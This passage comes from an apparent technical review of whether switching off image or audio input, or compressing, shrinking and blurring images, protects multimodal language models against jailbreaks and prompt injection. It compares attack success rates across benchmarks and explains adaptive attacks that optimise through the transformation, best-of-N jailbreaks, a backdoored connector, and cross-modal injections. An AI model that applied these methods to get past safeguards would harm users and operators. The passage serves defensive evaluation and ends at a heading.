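Several proofs that attacks become inevitable in large images assume that each class of images is spread widely over the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked this assumption and found that their images were much too concentrated for those proofs to apply. They leave open whether geometry, the images or the design of the networks explains the trend.

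The trend also has exceptions. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that robustness generally fell as images grew, but that under most of the attacks it was also worse for very small images. And in all these experiments on image size, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each size. A developer who shrinks images for an existing multimodal model is doing something different, because the model's weights stay the same and it may have seen few such images in training. I would therefore be

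 cautious about applying these results to such a model.

### The subset argument

The case for removing a modality altogether doesn't depend on any theory of input size. Let X be the set of inputs that a system accepts, and h(x) the harm that results from input x. The worst case is

W(X) = max h(x) over all x in X.

If a system already accepted requests without images, a developer who switches images off only removes possible inputs. Every input an attacker can still send was available before, so the worst case can't be worse than it was.

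Removing image input gives attackers no new options, since they could always have left the image out, but this guarantee is limited. The worst case may not improve, because some text attack may do as much harm as any image attack. The average case can even get worse, because some models, such as Qwen3-VL-2B, refuse fewer harmful requests when the image is removed. The guarantee also assumes that the model stays the same, so it doesn't hold if the developer switches to a separate text-only model with weaker safety training.

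Similar reasoning applies to input transformation. If a developer compresses every image, and users could already have uploaded the compressed versions, the model receives nothing it couldn't have received before. Compression therefore can't make the worst case worse, but it can make a particular image more harmful. Shrinking an image can reveal hidden words or turn one the model would have refused into one it accepts, and researchers have measured such harm from reduced resolution.

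Shrinking images can make the worst case for the whole system worse if a filter checks the original upload while the model receives a smaller copy. An attacker can then look for an image that is harmless at full size and harmful when small. This attack wasn't possible before the developer added the shrinking step, because the filter and the model received the same image. Running the filter on the smaller copy avoids the problem.

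Text conversion restricts the answering model's input more tightly. A 100-token caption carries at most about 1,660 bits, and an attack on the answering model must still work once converted to words. But the converter still processes the original image or sound, so an attacker can try to manipulate the caption or transcript. This adds little to a jailbreak, because the user could have typed the same words. Prompt injection is more worrying, because if the system inserts the caption into the user's message without marking its source, a third party's words may appear to be the user's own. The third party may not have been able to do that before, so the subset argument no longer guarantees that the worst case will not get worse.

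### What happens to the number of tests

Safety testers often choose several factors and test every combination, so each new factor multiplies the number of cases. In *MMJailBench*, a jailbreak benchmark, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine 272 harmful intents with 6 ways of framing the request, 5 kinds of accompanying image and 2 carriers (the instruction is either typed or written in an image). This gives

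272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 cases.

Without images, the last two factors disappear and 272 × 6 = 1,632 cases remain. A developer with the resources to collect 16,320 responses could then test each case ten times instead of once. Repeated tests are useful because models can answer the same request differently each time. At the usual 95% confidence level, one harmless answer is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, while ten in a row lower that limit to about 26%.

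Both grids cover only a tiny sample of possible inputs, because users can upload far more than five kinds of image and type far more than six framings. The tenfold reduction reflects this benchmark's design, and a benchmark with twenty kinds of image would show a larger reduction.

Switching images off more dependably helps a developer support the claim that a deployed model stays within the conditions tested. Software can reject every request that contains an image, and an auditor can check that it does. If images stay on, the developer has to argue that users' images resemble the ones in the tests. That is much harder to verify, and attackers will try to send images that don't. Even with images off, the claim covers only part of the input, because a user can still phrase a text request in a way that nobody tested. The developer also has to find every way images can reach the model. An assistant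 that takes screenshots or opens scanned documents may still pass images to the model after the upload button is removed.

The tests also have to match the system in use. Every case in Wang and colleagues' main grid includes an image, even when the instruction is typed. A developer who switches images off therefore can't reuse a tenth of the results and has to run the 1,632 text-only cases again, because removing an image can change whether a model refuses. A developer who shrinks or compresses images has to test with that step in place, and one who converts them to text has to include attacks on the converter.

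## Does switching off images or audio lower an attacker's success?

Switching off image inputs stops every attack that needs an image, but a user who wants a forbidden answer can usually type the request instead. Several recent studies have given models the same harmful requests in more than one modality. On average, text attacks succeed about as often as image and audio attacks, and sometimes more often. Removing a modality could still help if some requests succeed only in that modality, which these averages don't show.

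### The same scenario with and without an image

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, used 363 harmful scenarios from 26 experienced testers, covering illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image, both using the same strategy, such as role play. The researchers sent them to four models in English and Mexican Spanish, and nine native speakers of each language rated how harmful the responses were. That gives

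363 × 2 × 4 × 2 × 9 = 52,272 ratings.

Text-only attacks succeeded in 26.0% of ratings, and attacks with an image succeeded in 24.4%. The statistical analysis found no clear overall difference. The table gives the percentage for each model. Pixtral Large comes from the French company Mistral, and Qwen Omni from Alibaba.

| Model | English, text only | English, with image | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with image |
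|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4 | 45.5 | 33.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 34.8 |

In English, only Pixtral Large showed a clear difference, with text doing better by about 10 points. In Spanish, all four models showed a difference, but none was larger than 3 points.

The ranking of the models changed with the language. Across both versions, Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable in English, at 50.5% to Qwen Omni's 31.2%, but in Spanish Qwen Omni's rate was higher, at 35.6% to 32.0%. More lenient Spanish-speaking raters would have lowered both models' rates, but Qwen Omni's rose, so the language probably affected how the models behaved. Developers therefore can't assume that a comparison made in English holds in other languages.

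Ford and colleagues suggest that manipulative wording works less well in Spanish because models learned to respond to it mainly in English, while images depend less on language. In line with this, switching to Spanish cut the odds of success for role play by more than half, while attacks using a harmful image did better. But the average success rate of all versions with images also fell, from 26.7% in English to about 22% in Spanish, so the explanation doesn't seem to hold for image attacks in general.

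The threshold for success was low. Raters scored harm from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted, so a response that one rater found mildly harmful added to the success rate. In the versions with an image, testers paired harmful text with a harmless picture in 211 of the 363 scenarios, put the harmful words inside the image in 89, and used a harmful image with an innocent or ambiguous caption in 63. The overall comparison therefore mostly shows what happens when an attacker adds a picture to a text attack, and is weaker evidence about attacks that depend on the image.

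The gap between text and images also changes as models develop. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested the same scenarios in English on the previous generation of models. The success rate of text-only attacks fell from 30.1% on GPT-4o to 17.7% on GPT-5, while the rate for attacks with an image rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. Claude's rates moved in the same directions, from 14.3% to 11.6% for text and from 7.0% to 10.9% with an image. Differences between the two rounds of rating may explain part of these changes, but if developers are improving text safety faster than image safety, removing images could become more useful than the older results suggest.

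### Typing an instruction or writing it in an image

Wang and colleagues tested a narrower difference in their benchmark, MMJailBench. They presented the same harmful instruction either as typed text or as text inside an image, and kept the accompanying picture the same. They ran all 16,320 cases on each of 16 models, collecting 261,120 responses. Their threshold for a successful attack was stricter than Ford and colleagues' because an automated judge had to score the response at least 4 out of 5, meaning that it offered usable help with the harmful request.

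| Instruction | Responses | Misunderstood | Attack success rate | Attack success rate without misunderstood cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 130,560 | 0.37% | 50.70% | 50.89% |
| Written in an image | 130,560 | 4.14% | 40.59% | 42.34% |

Typed instructions had a success rate about 10 points higher than instructions written in images. Models misunderstood the images more often, but this explains little of the gap. The last column divides successes by the number of responses in which the model understood the task, and typed instructions still lead by 8.6 points.

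Three models account for most of this lead. Wang and colleagues give the size of each model's gap but not its direction, though the direction of the largest gaps can be worked out. The 16 gaps add up to 212.5 points. Typed instructions lead by an average of 10.1 points, or about 162 in total, so instructions in images must have worked better on at least one model, by about 25 points in total. The three largest gaps, for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (50.5 points), Kimi K2.5 (34.6) and Gemini 3 Flash (34.3), are each bigger than 25 points, so typed instructions must have worked better on those models. Without those three, the average lead of typed instructions shrinks to about 3 points.

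On average, the picture's content also affected the attack success rate much more than its presence did. Attacks succeeded 34.8% of the time with no picture, 37.0% with a blank one, and about 35.5% with random noise or a nature scene. With a picture relevant to the request, the rate ranged from 43.2% for a dangerous scene to 47.7% for a document that appeared to authorise the activity. Blank images had large effects on individual models, as described earlier, but they raised the rate for some and lowered it for others, so these effects can cancel out in an average.

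These results suggest that removing the relevant picture would lower an attacker's success by about 8 to 13 points if nothing else changed. They don't directly measure a text-only system, because each figure appears to pool typed instructions with ones written in images. The attacker could also reword the request. The most successful of the benchmark's six framings beat the least successful by more than 40 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, success ranged from under 1% to over 91% depending on the framing. An attacker who loses the picture may therefore succeed at least as often as before by finding a better framing.

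### Text attacks read aloud

A user can also take a jailbreak written for text and have a speech program read it aloud. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this with three published methods on five models that accept speech. They compared the typed and spoken versions with four attacks designed for audio, such as editing the recording or staging a dialogue. They used 100 harmful requests and scored each response from 0 to 1 by how specifically and convincingly it complied, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of attacks succeeded.

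Plain requests scored 0.04 when typed and 0.05 when spoken. The three jailbreak methods averaged 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 when typed, and 0.45, 0.70 and 0.61 when read aloud. The four audio attacks averaged between 0.23 and 0.62. Two of the three jailbreak methods therefore worked about as well read aloud as the best audio attacks, and typing them worked best. Switching off audio would make little difference, on average, to an attacker who can type.

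InteractiveOmni was an exception. Text jailbreaks read aloud to this model scored 0.21 to 0.35, while two of the audio attacks scored 0.63 and 0.69. Typed jailbreaks still did as well or better, scoring 0.68 to 0.94.

The researchers' explanation is that training teaches these models to represent a sentence in much the same way whether someone types it or speaks it. They support this with a mathematical bound. Suppose that speech and text with the same meaning produce two distributions of vectors inside a model, and that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is less than δ. The probability of an unsafe answer then satisfies

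|P_audio(unsafe) − P_text(unsafe)| ≤ √(δ/2).

The more closely a model's representation of speech matches its representation of text, the less its safety can differ between the two. For PAP, one of the three text methods, the estimated divergence between the representations was 0.02 on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which limits the difference to 0.1. The measured scores were 0.84 for typed prompts and 0.75 for spoken ones. On InteractiveOmni, the divergence estimates were above 3, so the limit exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The limit applies in both directions, so a model that learns to refuse a text jailbreak should also refuse the spoken version if its representations are similar enough.

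Removing text input and accepting only speech also gives limited protection. Chen, Yu and colleagues took text jailbreaks that had worked on Qwen3-Omni, had them read aloud, and sent the recordings to four other models. The three text methods had average success rates of 0.48, 0.58 and 0.71, compared with 0.21 and 0.27 for two audio-only attacks. The comparison favours the text methods because the researchers selected prompts that had already worked on one model and did not do the same for the audio attacks. Even so, the results show that an attacker can prepare a jailbreak on a model that accepts text and use it against one that accepts only speech.

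Other studies find that models' refusals are weaker when requests use images or audio instead of text. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, gave two open models matched unsafe requests as text and as synthetic speech. Their measure of the drop in safety with speech was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. *Beyond Text* (2025) reports that plain typed requests almost never worked, while versions using images or sound worked more often. Simply reading certain dangerous technical requests aloud worked up to a quarter of the time.

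These findings are compatible with Chen, Yu and colleagues' results because the comparison here is with a plain typed request, the weakest text attack. Beating a plain request doesn't show that an image or a recording beats a good text jailbreak. The comparison matters for casual users who wouldn't look for a jailbreak, but a determined attacker would use the best text attack available.

### What happens with thousands of tries

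The idea that attackers can substitute one modality for another appeared in earlier work. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that sends random variations of the same request until the model gives a harmful answer. The attack needs no access to the model's weights and works with text, images of text, and speech. The tests covered 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 tries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. People checked every response that an automated judge flagged as harmful.

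With 7,200 tries, the attack succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-4o as text and on 56% as images. Images were less successful than text on every model tested with both. However, the GPT-4o tests used the low-detail image setting, and resolution can change the gap between text and images. Audio was more successful than text on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the attack succeeded on 59% of audio requests, about 10 points more than text with the same number of tries.

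Success also kept rising with the number of tries N, roughly following

−log(success rate) = aN^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the modality. A single plain text request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while 10,000 variations got harmful answers to 78% of requests. An attacker who loses one modality can therefore make up some of the loss with more tries in another, unless the developer limits repeated attempts. These models are long out of date and the percentages probably don't apply to current ones, but more recent comparisons face the same problem, because they usually give the attacker only one try in each modality.

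### Why similar averages can hide a benefit

Imagine an attacker with 100 harmful requests. Text gets answers to 26 of them and images to 24, and 15 of the requests work both ways. An attacker who can use both gets answers to

26 + 24 − 15 = 35 requests.

If the developer switches images off, the attacker's total falls from 35 to 26, a drop of about a quarter, even though text was already slightly more effective than images. The size of the drop depends on how many of the 24 requests that work with images also work with text. Removing images would change nothing if all of them did, and would cut the total from 50 to 26 if none did.

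More generally, let T and M be the shares of requests that succeed through text and through the other modality, and B the share that succeed through both. Removing the other modality lowers the attacker's total by M − B. If researchers publish only T and M, the reduction could lie anywhere in the range

max(0, M − T) ≤ M − B ≤ min(M, 1 − T).

For averages like Ford and colleagues', the range is 0 to about 24 points, which is too wide to guide a decision. The range is more informative when one modality already works on most requests. In Hughes and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, text succeeded on 87% of requests, so images could add at most 13 points. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, audio did better than text, so removing audio would have lowered the attacker's total by at least 10 points if the number of text attempts had stayed the same.

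The main results of these studies don't include the overlap. Ford and colleagues released their ratings, so others could calculate it from the paired versions. They also found that results varied more between scenarios than between models. This suggests that some scenarios tend to work in both versions, and that the overlap is larger than the roughly 6% expected by chance.

Two other benchmarks come close to measuring how much the successful requests overlap across modalities. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts the same harmful requests into several modalities, but its consistency score compares averages for groups of requests, which can match even when different requests succeed. *CSR-Bench* (2026) scores each combination of image and text, rewrites it as a single sentence, and subtracts the sentence's score from the combination's. The results for individual items would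 show the overlap, but an average of the differences would not, because gains and losses cancel out.

We can work out the overlap from published figures for one very simple case, a harmful request with and without a blank image. Zhang, Feng and colleagues sent each model 655 such requests, both with and without the image. Let a be the number a model answered only without the image, and b the number it answered only with the image. The refusal rates give a − b, and the researchers also report log((a + 0.5)/(b + 0.5)), so we can solve for a and b. For MiMo-VL-7B-RL, the difference is −159 and the logarithm is −3.24, which gives a = 6 and b = 165. Where the two refusal rates are almost equal, as for InternVL3.5-8B, the published confidence interval gives a better estimate of a and b.

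| Model | Answered as text | Answered with a blank image | Answered only with the image | Answered in at least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 40 | 199 | 165 | 205 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 151 | 49 | 4 | 155 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | 152 | 148 | about 38 | about 190 |

InternVL3.5-8B answered almost the same number of requests in both forms, but the requests it answered differed. A user who could try both forms would get answers to about 29% of the requests, compared with 23% if the developer removed images. Comparing the average success rates for the two forms would not reveal this benefit. Removing images would cut the total by four fifths for MiMo-VL-7B-RL but make almost no difference for Gemma 3 12B, so the value of the restriction varies greatly between models.

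These figures are more useful for showing how to run this kind of test than for estimating how often real attacks succeed. A blank image is not designed to defeat safety training, and the judge checked only whether the model refused, not whether its answer was useful to an attacker. Chance also affects the results, because the researchers sent each request only once in each form, and the models did not always behave the same way when the researchers repeated the test. Some of the 38 requests that InternVL3.5-8B answered only when the image was included might also have worked without it on a second try.

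Comparisons like this can overstate the benefit of removing images because the attacker also loses a try. In the invented example, the attacker has two tries while images are on, one with text and one with an image, but only one after the developer removes them. If a fairer test allowed a second text attempt, and it succeeded on five of the nine requests that had needed an image, the total after removal would be 31 instead of 26. The restriction would then have prevented four successes instead of nine. Hughes and colleagues found that repeating a successful prompt produced another harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so the difference between one try and two can be substantial. To measure what images add, researchers would need to compare attempts using text and images with an equal number of varied text-only attempts.

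### When an attacker cannot switch to text

All these comparisons concern jailbreaks, where the attacker can normally type. Someone attempting a prompt injection can use only the inputs they can influence, which may be just one. Suppose a company's staff type questions to an assistant about photographs that customers send in. A malicious customer can put instructions in a photograph but cannot type to the assistant. If such attacks succeed 24% of the time, switching off image input lowers that rate to zero, however often text attacks succeed.

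If customers can also send the assistant written messages, they can move their instructions from images into those messages. Similarly, if a developer gives a web-browsing assistant the text of each page instead of screenshots, instructions in that text will still reach the model. To judge whether removing images would stop injections, a developer has to list every way outside content can enter the system and check which ones would remain.

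An outsider who can switch to text may still lose some control over what the model writes. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, described earlier, computed images were far better than computed text at making LLaVA write exactly what the attacker wanted. Those attackers had the model's weights, though, and an ordinary written instruction might have worked better than computed text. Still, the similar averages for text and image jailbreaks are poor evidence that text can replace an image when an injection needs exact output.

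An attacker may also want to disrupt a service rather than extract harmful answers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues mention an attacker who can attach an image to someone else's request. On Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, adding a blank image raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 5.8% to 23.0%. Neutral filler text also made the model more cautious, but by less than half as much. An attacker who could add only text would probably cause less disruption, at least with filler of that kind.

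## Do downsampling, compression and noise stop manipulated images?

A developer whose product needs images can still change each one before the model receives it. Compressing, shrinking or blurring an image often breaks a perturbation if the attacker did not plan for that step. Most of this protection disappears against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. Readable words in an image usually survive these changes.

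### What the transformations remove

Most of these methods rely on a difference between photographs and computed perturbations. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so averaging them changes little. A perturbation can raise one pixel's value and lower the next, in which case averaging cancels much of it.

Shrinking an image by a factor of k on each side turns every k×k block of pixels into roughly one average. If the perturbation changes each pixel by ε in an unrelated direction, the average of k² such changes has a typical size of

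ε√(k²) / k² = ε/k.

A fourfold reduction would therefore cut a change of 16 colour steps to about 4. This can stop an attack completely. Bailey and colleagues' download image, for example, stopped working when they halved the limit on its pixel changes. But if the attacker moves all 16 pixels of a block in the same direction, the average still moves by the full 16 steps. Blurring has a similar effect without reducing the number of pixels, because it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

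JPEG compression works on blocks of 8×8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step q:

c′ = q × round(c/q).

The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which people see less well, and they grow as the quality setting falls. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, the step q is 16 for the flat tone and 99 for the finest pattern. A perturbation that changes c by less than q/2 often disappears, though it can survive if c was near a rounding boundary.

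Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values. At 4 bits, each colour has 16 levels instead of 256, spaced about 17 of the original steps apart. Rounding usually removes a change of a few steps, but it only distorts a change of 32 steps.

Adding random noise may mask the attacker's computed changes without removing them, but the attacker has the advantage. By the square-root rule described earlier, a computed change to the 588 colour values in a 14×14-pixel patch can have about 24 times the effect of random noise of the same size.

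Diffusion-based purification uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. The defender adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then has the model reconstruct a plausible image. This tends to remove anything that doesn't look like part of an ordinary picture, but it may also alter real details.

### When the attacker did not plan for the defence

In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) computed an image that made Qwen-VL, an open model from 2023, answer harmful requests. They then altered the finished image in various ways and tested it on 100 requests.

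| Change to the image | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6 |
| Shrunk to 90% and enlarged again | 10 |
| Blurred slightly | 9 |
| Blurred more | 3 |
| Cropped to 90% and enlarged again | 7 |
| Brightness and contrast lowered by 10% | 16 |
| Brightness and contrast raised by 10% | 85 |
| Weak noise (σ = 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1) | 91 |
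| Stronger noise (σ = 0.05) | 19 |

JPEG compression at quality 90 is hard to notice, yet it stopped nearly the whole attack. Some of the remaining 6% may be requests that the model would have answered anyway. Slightly darkening the image worked almost as well, which suggests that the attack depended on exact pixel values. Weak noise had no effect, as the rule predicts, but the rule doesn't explain why noise of about 13 colour steps was so effective. A real model has many layers, and noise may disrupt an attack in ways that a calculation for one unit doesn't capture.

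JPEG compression and random resizing with padding also weakened a prompt injection attack. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed images that made a model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's. On one set of photographs, the attack worked 90% to 100% of the time across five older open models, and JPEG compression cut this to between 6% and 13%. On two other sets of images, 7% to 25% of attacks succeeded despite JPEG compression. With random resizing and padding, 5% to 39% of attacks succeeded across all three sets, and this defense was weaker than JPEG compression in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and image set.

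It is a little surprising that JPEG broke most of the attacks, because Yang and colleagues had designed the perturbation to avoid fine patterns. They did this to make it less noticeable to people, but it should also have helped the perturbation survive JPEG. Removing fine patterns is therefore probably not the only reason compression works.

Some perturbations survive transformations even though they weren't designed to. *PrivMark* (2026) describes a perturbation that people could add to their own photographs so that models reveal less private information about them. It raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from 2.8% to 72.7%. The rate was still 71.2% after a resize to 90%, but fell to 44.8% after JPEG compression at quality 90 and 23.7% at quality 50. A slight resize barely affected this perturbation, although it ruined Li and colleagues' attack. The two experiments used different models and methods,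 so it's unclear which difference matters. A developer can't assume that a transformation that works on one model will work on another.

### Attacking through the defence

Cleaning images this way predates multimodal chatbots. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five methods on image classifiers: cropping, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and two ways of rebuilding an image. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks when the attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the defence, and 90% when the attacker didn't have the weights.

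Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* how to attack through such defences, and reduced the accuracy of Guo and colleagues' defended classifiers to 0%. The attacker includes the transformation T in the computation. Instead of finding a change δ that works on the image x + δ, the attacker solves

minimise −log p(y | T(x + δ), t),

where t is the typed request and y the answer the attacker wants, as before. The perturbation then only has to work after compression or blurring.

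Attackers can still use gradients when the developer rounds pixel values. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction for changing the pixel. To get around this, the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient and round normally when checking the result, or replace the rounding with a smooth approximation. Blurring doesn't require either workaround, because it is a weighted average and gradients pass through it. If the developer picks the transformation at random each time, the attacker can minimise the average loss over many random choices. This takes more computation, but it can work if one perturbation survives most of the choices.

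*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on a multimodal model. A connector is the small network that passes an encoder's vectors to the language model, like the merger in Qwen3.8. In the paper's scenario, an attacker publishes a connector with a hidden weakness and a developer builds it into a product. The attacker then uploads images with computed changes of up to 32/255, which make the model write a fixed phrase. Without a defence, the attack worked 99.5% of the time on PandaGPT, an open model. The table also shows how much each defence lowered a caption quality score for ordinary images. The score was about 0.185 without a defence.

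| Defence | Fixed attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | Loss in caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 0.006 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.0 | 88.5 | 0.003 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 0.005 |
| Blur, σ = 0.5 | 29.5 | 98.0 | 0.006 |
| Blur, σ = 1.0 | 0.0 | 97.5 | 0.011 |
| Blur, σ = 1.5 | 0.0 | 97.0 | 0.014 |
| 6 bits per colour | 98.9 | 99.0 | 0.007 |
| 5 bits per colour | 82.0 | 98.8 | 0.005 |
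| 4 bits per colour | 0.0 | 99.0 | 0.004 |

An attacker who knows that images are compressed with JPEG at quality 75 could still succeed 93% of the time, but a developer who tested only the fixed attack would conclude that the compression gives complete protection. Stronger compression made the adaptive attack somewhat less successful, but stronger blur had little effect, probably because the attacker can switch to smoother changes that blurring preserves.

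The attacker in this experiment had trained the connector to respond to such images and had copies of the other components. These advantages are unusual, so an ordinary model might resist adaptive attacks better. Training the connector this way helped the attack but wasn't essential, since computed images still produced the phrase 81.5% of the time with an untampered connector and no defence.

An adaptive attacker also has to know or guess the transformation, but keeping it secret probably wouldn't help for long. JPEG compression and resizing are obvious guesses, and some providers publish their resizing rules. A private model is a bigger obstacle because the attacker has to compute the image on other models, and image jailbreaks rarely transfer between models, as described earlier.

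### Why some attacks survive without adapting

Attacks that make a model misidentify what is in an image transfer better to other models, and they can also withstand transformations that the attacker didn't plan for. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues used open image encoders to compute pixel changes of up to 16/255 that made one picture resemble another, the target, to a model. They sent the altered pictures to six commercial models from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o judged that the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target picture were similar enough.

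With no added defence, 85.5% of attacks succeeded in tests on 100 pairs of pictures per model. JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered the success rate only to 80.3%, 4-bit colour to 77.8%, and a method that smooths differences between neighbouring pixels to 73.7%. The most effective defences were a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3×3 neighbourhood (60.5%), and two neural networks that clean images, ComDefend (61.8%) and DISCO (58.7%). The average success rate across the six defences was 68.8%.

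The sample of 100 pairs favoured the attack, which succeeded 75.0% of the time on 1,000 pairs with no added defence. In an August 2026 test on newer models, also without a defence, it succeeded 75.6% of the time on Claude Opus 5 and between 55.7% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6. Jia and colleagues did not design the perturbation with any of the six defences in mind, but they varied the brightness and colour balance while computing it so that it would work on encoders that process images differently. Without these variations, success on the six original models fell from 85.5% to 67.5% with no defence. An attack that has to work on unfamiliar models can't depend on exact pixel values, which may be why it also tolerates compression.

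The attacker's goal can also make success easier. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They placed a small, natural-looking patch in the camera's view, with no limit on how much it could differ from the part of the scene it covered. The average success rate was 79% to 100%, depending on the model and the attacker's access to it, and the researchers report that the attack remained effective under common input transformations. They also used a printed patch to freeze a real robot arm, so the patch had to survive printing, changes in lighting and capture by the camera. The arm resumed its task when they removed the patch.

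Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the robot failed its task. OpenVLA, one of the two models, failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless patch. A defence that blurs the robot's view can also cause failures, which would count as successful attacks. So attack success under such a defence is weaker evidence of the attacker's control than it seems.

In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used smaller changes, averaging at most 8/255 per pixel, to make eight models describe pictures wrongly. Diffusion-based purification was the best of four defences, lowering the attack's average success rate from 43.3% to 25.8%. JPEG compression lowered it to 29.4%, and bit-depth reduction only to 42.0%. On GPT-4o, though, JPEG lowered the rate from 16.6% to 8.4%, and purification only to 12.6%. Purification therefore doesn't always protect better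 than JPEG, even though it takes more computation. Some of the remaining wrong descriptions may also be mistakes the models would have made without an attack.

The next table compares results under JPEG compression from five of these studies. The studies used different compression settings and measures of success, so the change within each row is more informative than the differences between rows.

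| Study | Attacker's goal | Largest change | No defence (%) | With JPEG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Harmful answers | at most 32/255 | 92 | 6 |
| Yang and colleagues, first image set | A different task | at most 24/255 | 90–100 | 6–13 |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues, fixed | A fixed phrase | 32/255 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues, adaptive | A fixed phrase | 32/255 | 99.5 | 82.5–93 |
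| Zhang, Bai and colleagues | Any wrong description | 8/255 on average | 43 | 29 |
| Jia and colleagues | The description of another picture | 16/255 | 86 | 80 |

The evidence is clearest for the effect of adapting the attack, because Wang, Bai and colleagues varied this while keeping the model and the goal the same. The goal probably matters too, because a fixed phrase has to come out word for word, while many different descriptions would count as wrong. Among attacks that weren't adapted, those that needed a particular response from the language model mostly failed under JPEG compression, while those that only had to change what the model recognised mostly survived.

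The effect of the change's size is harder to assess. Under JPEG compression, Jia and colleagues' attack kept about 94% of its successes and Zhang, Bai and colleagues' kept 68%, which fits the idea that larger changes survive better. But the two attacks had different goals and used different methods. Size can't be the whole explanation, because fixed attacks with changes of up to 32/255 failed completely under JPEG. Wang, Bai and colleagues' bit-depth results show how the size of a change and the strength of a defence interact. With 6 bits, colour levels are about 4 steps apart, and rounding barely affected changes of up to 32 steps. With 4 bits, the levels are 17 steps apart, and the fixed attack stopped working.

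### Voting and detection

A developer can also run the model on several altered copies of an image and combine the answers. SmoothVLM does this by hiding random parts of each copy. When Yang and colleagues tested five defences against their injection, SmoothVLM kept the injection's success rate below 10% on every model and image set, and was usually the best of the five.

A simple calculation shows both the strength and the weakness of this approach. Suppose the system follows the majority of five copies, and the attack works on each copy independently with probability p. The chance that it wins the vote is

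10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

Suppose a model processes five altered copies of an image and a majority vote decides the answer. If an attack has a 30% chance of working on each copy, and the copies are independent, it has about a 16% chance of winning the vote, so voting roughly halves the attacker's success. If the attack has a 70% chance on each copy, its chance of winning rises to 84%, so voting helps the attacker. Copies of the same image are not really independent, but the 50% threshold still matters, because an adaptive attacker can design the image to work on most of the altered copies. Voting also requires running the model several times for each image.

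Transformations can also help detect an attack. *GapAttack* (2026) reports tests on ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and sound as vectors in a shared space. The tests compared each image's vector with that of its JPEG-compressed copy. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.93 for an ordinary image but only about 0.50 for attacked images. A developer could therefore flag images whose vectors change unusually when compressed, without having to give the model a degraded image.

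This signal depends on compression disrupting the attack. If an attacker designs an image to work after compression, the original and the compressed copy may both resemble the target, so their vectors may agree. Some of the attacks in *GapAttack* still worked after JPEG compression even though they weren't designed to, making a model produce a chosen caption up to 35% of the time.

### The effect on ordinary images

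The loss of accuracy on ordinary images looks small in Wang, Bai and colleagues' tests. The caption score fell by 0.003 to 0.014, or about 2% to 8% of its original value. Stronger blur clearly lowered the score more, but stronger JPEG compression (quality 50) lowered it less than weaker compression (quality 75) did. Differences of a few thousandths are probably mostly due to chance.

The score measures whether a caption names the right objects, their properties and how they relate, which a model can often work out from a blurry picture. Someone who uploads a scanned contract or a chart with small labels could lose much more information. *PrivMark* notes that JPEG at quality 50 visibly degrades a photograph. Purification with a diffusion model could remove a small detail or add a false one without leaving any visible blur. In a medical scan, such a change could be more dangerous than obviously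 poor image quality.

### Why written instructions survive

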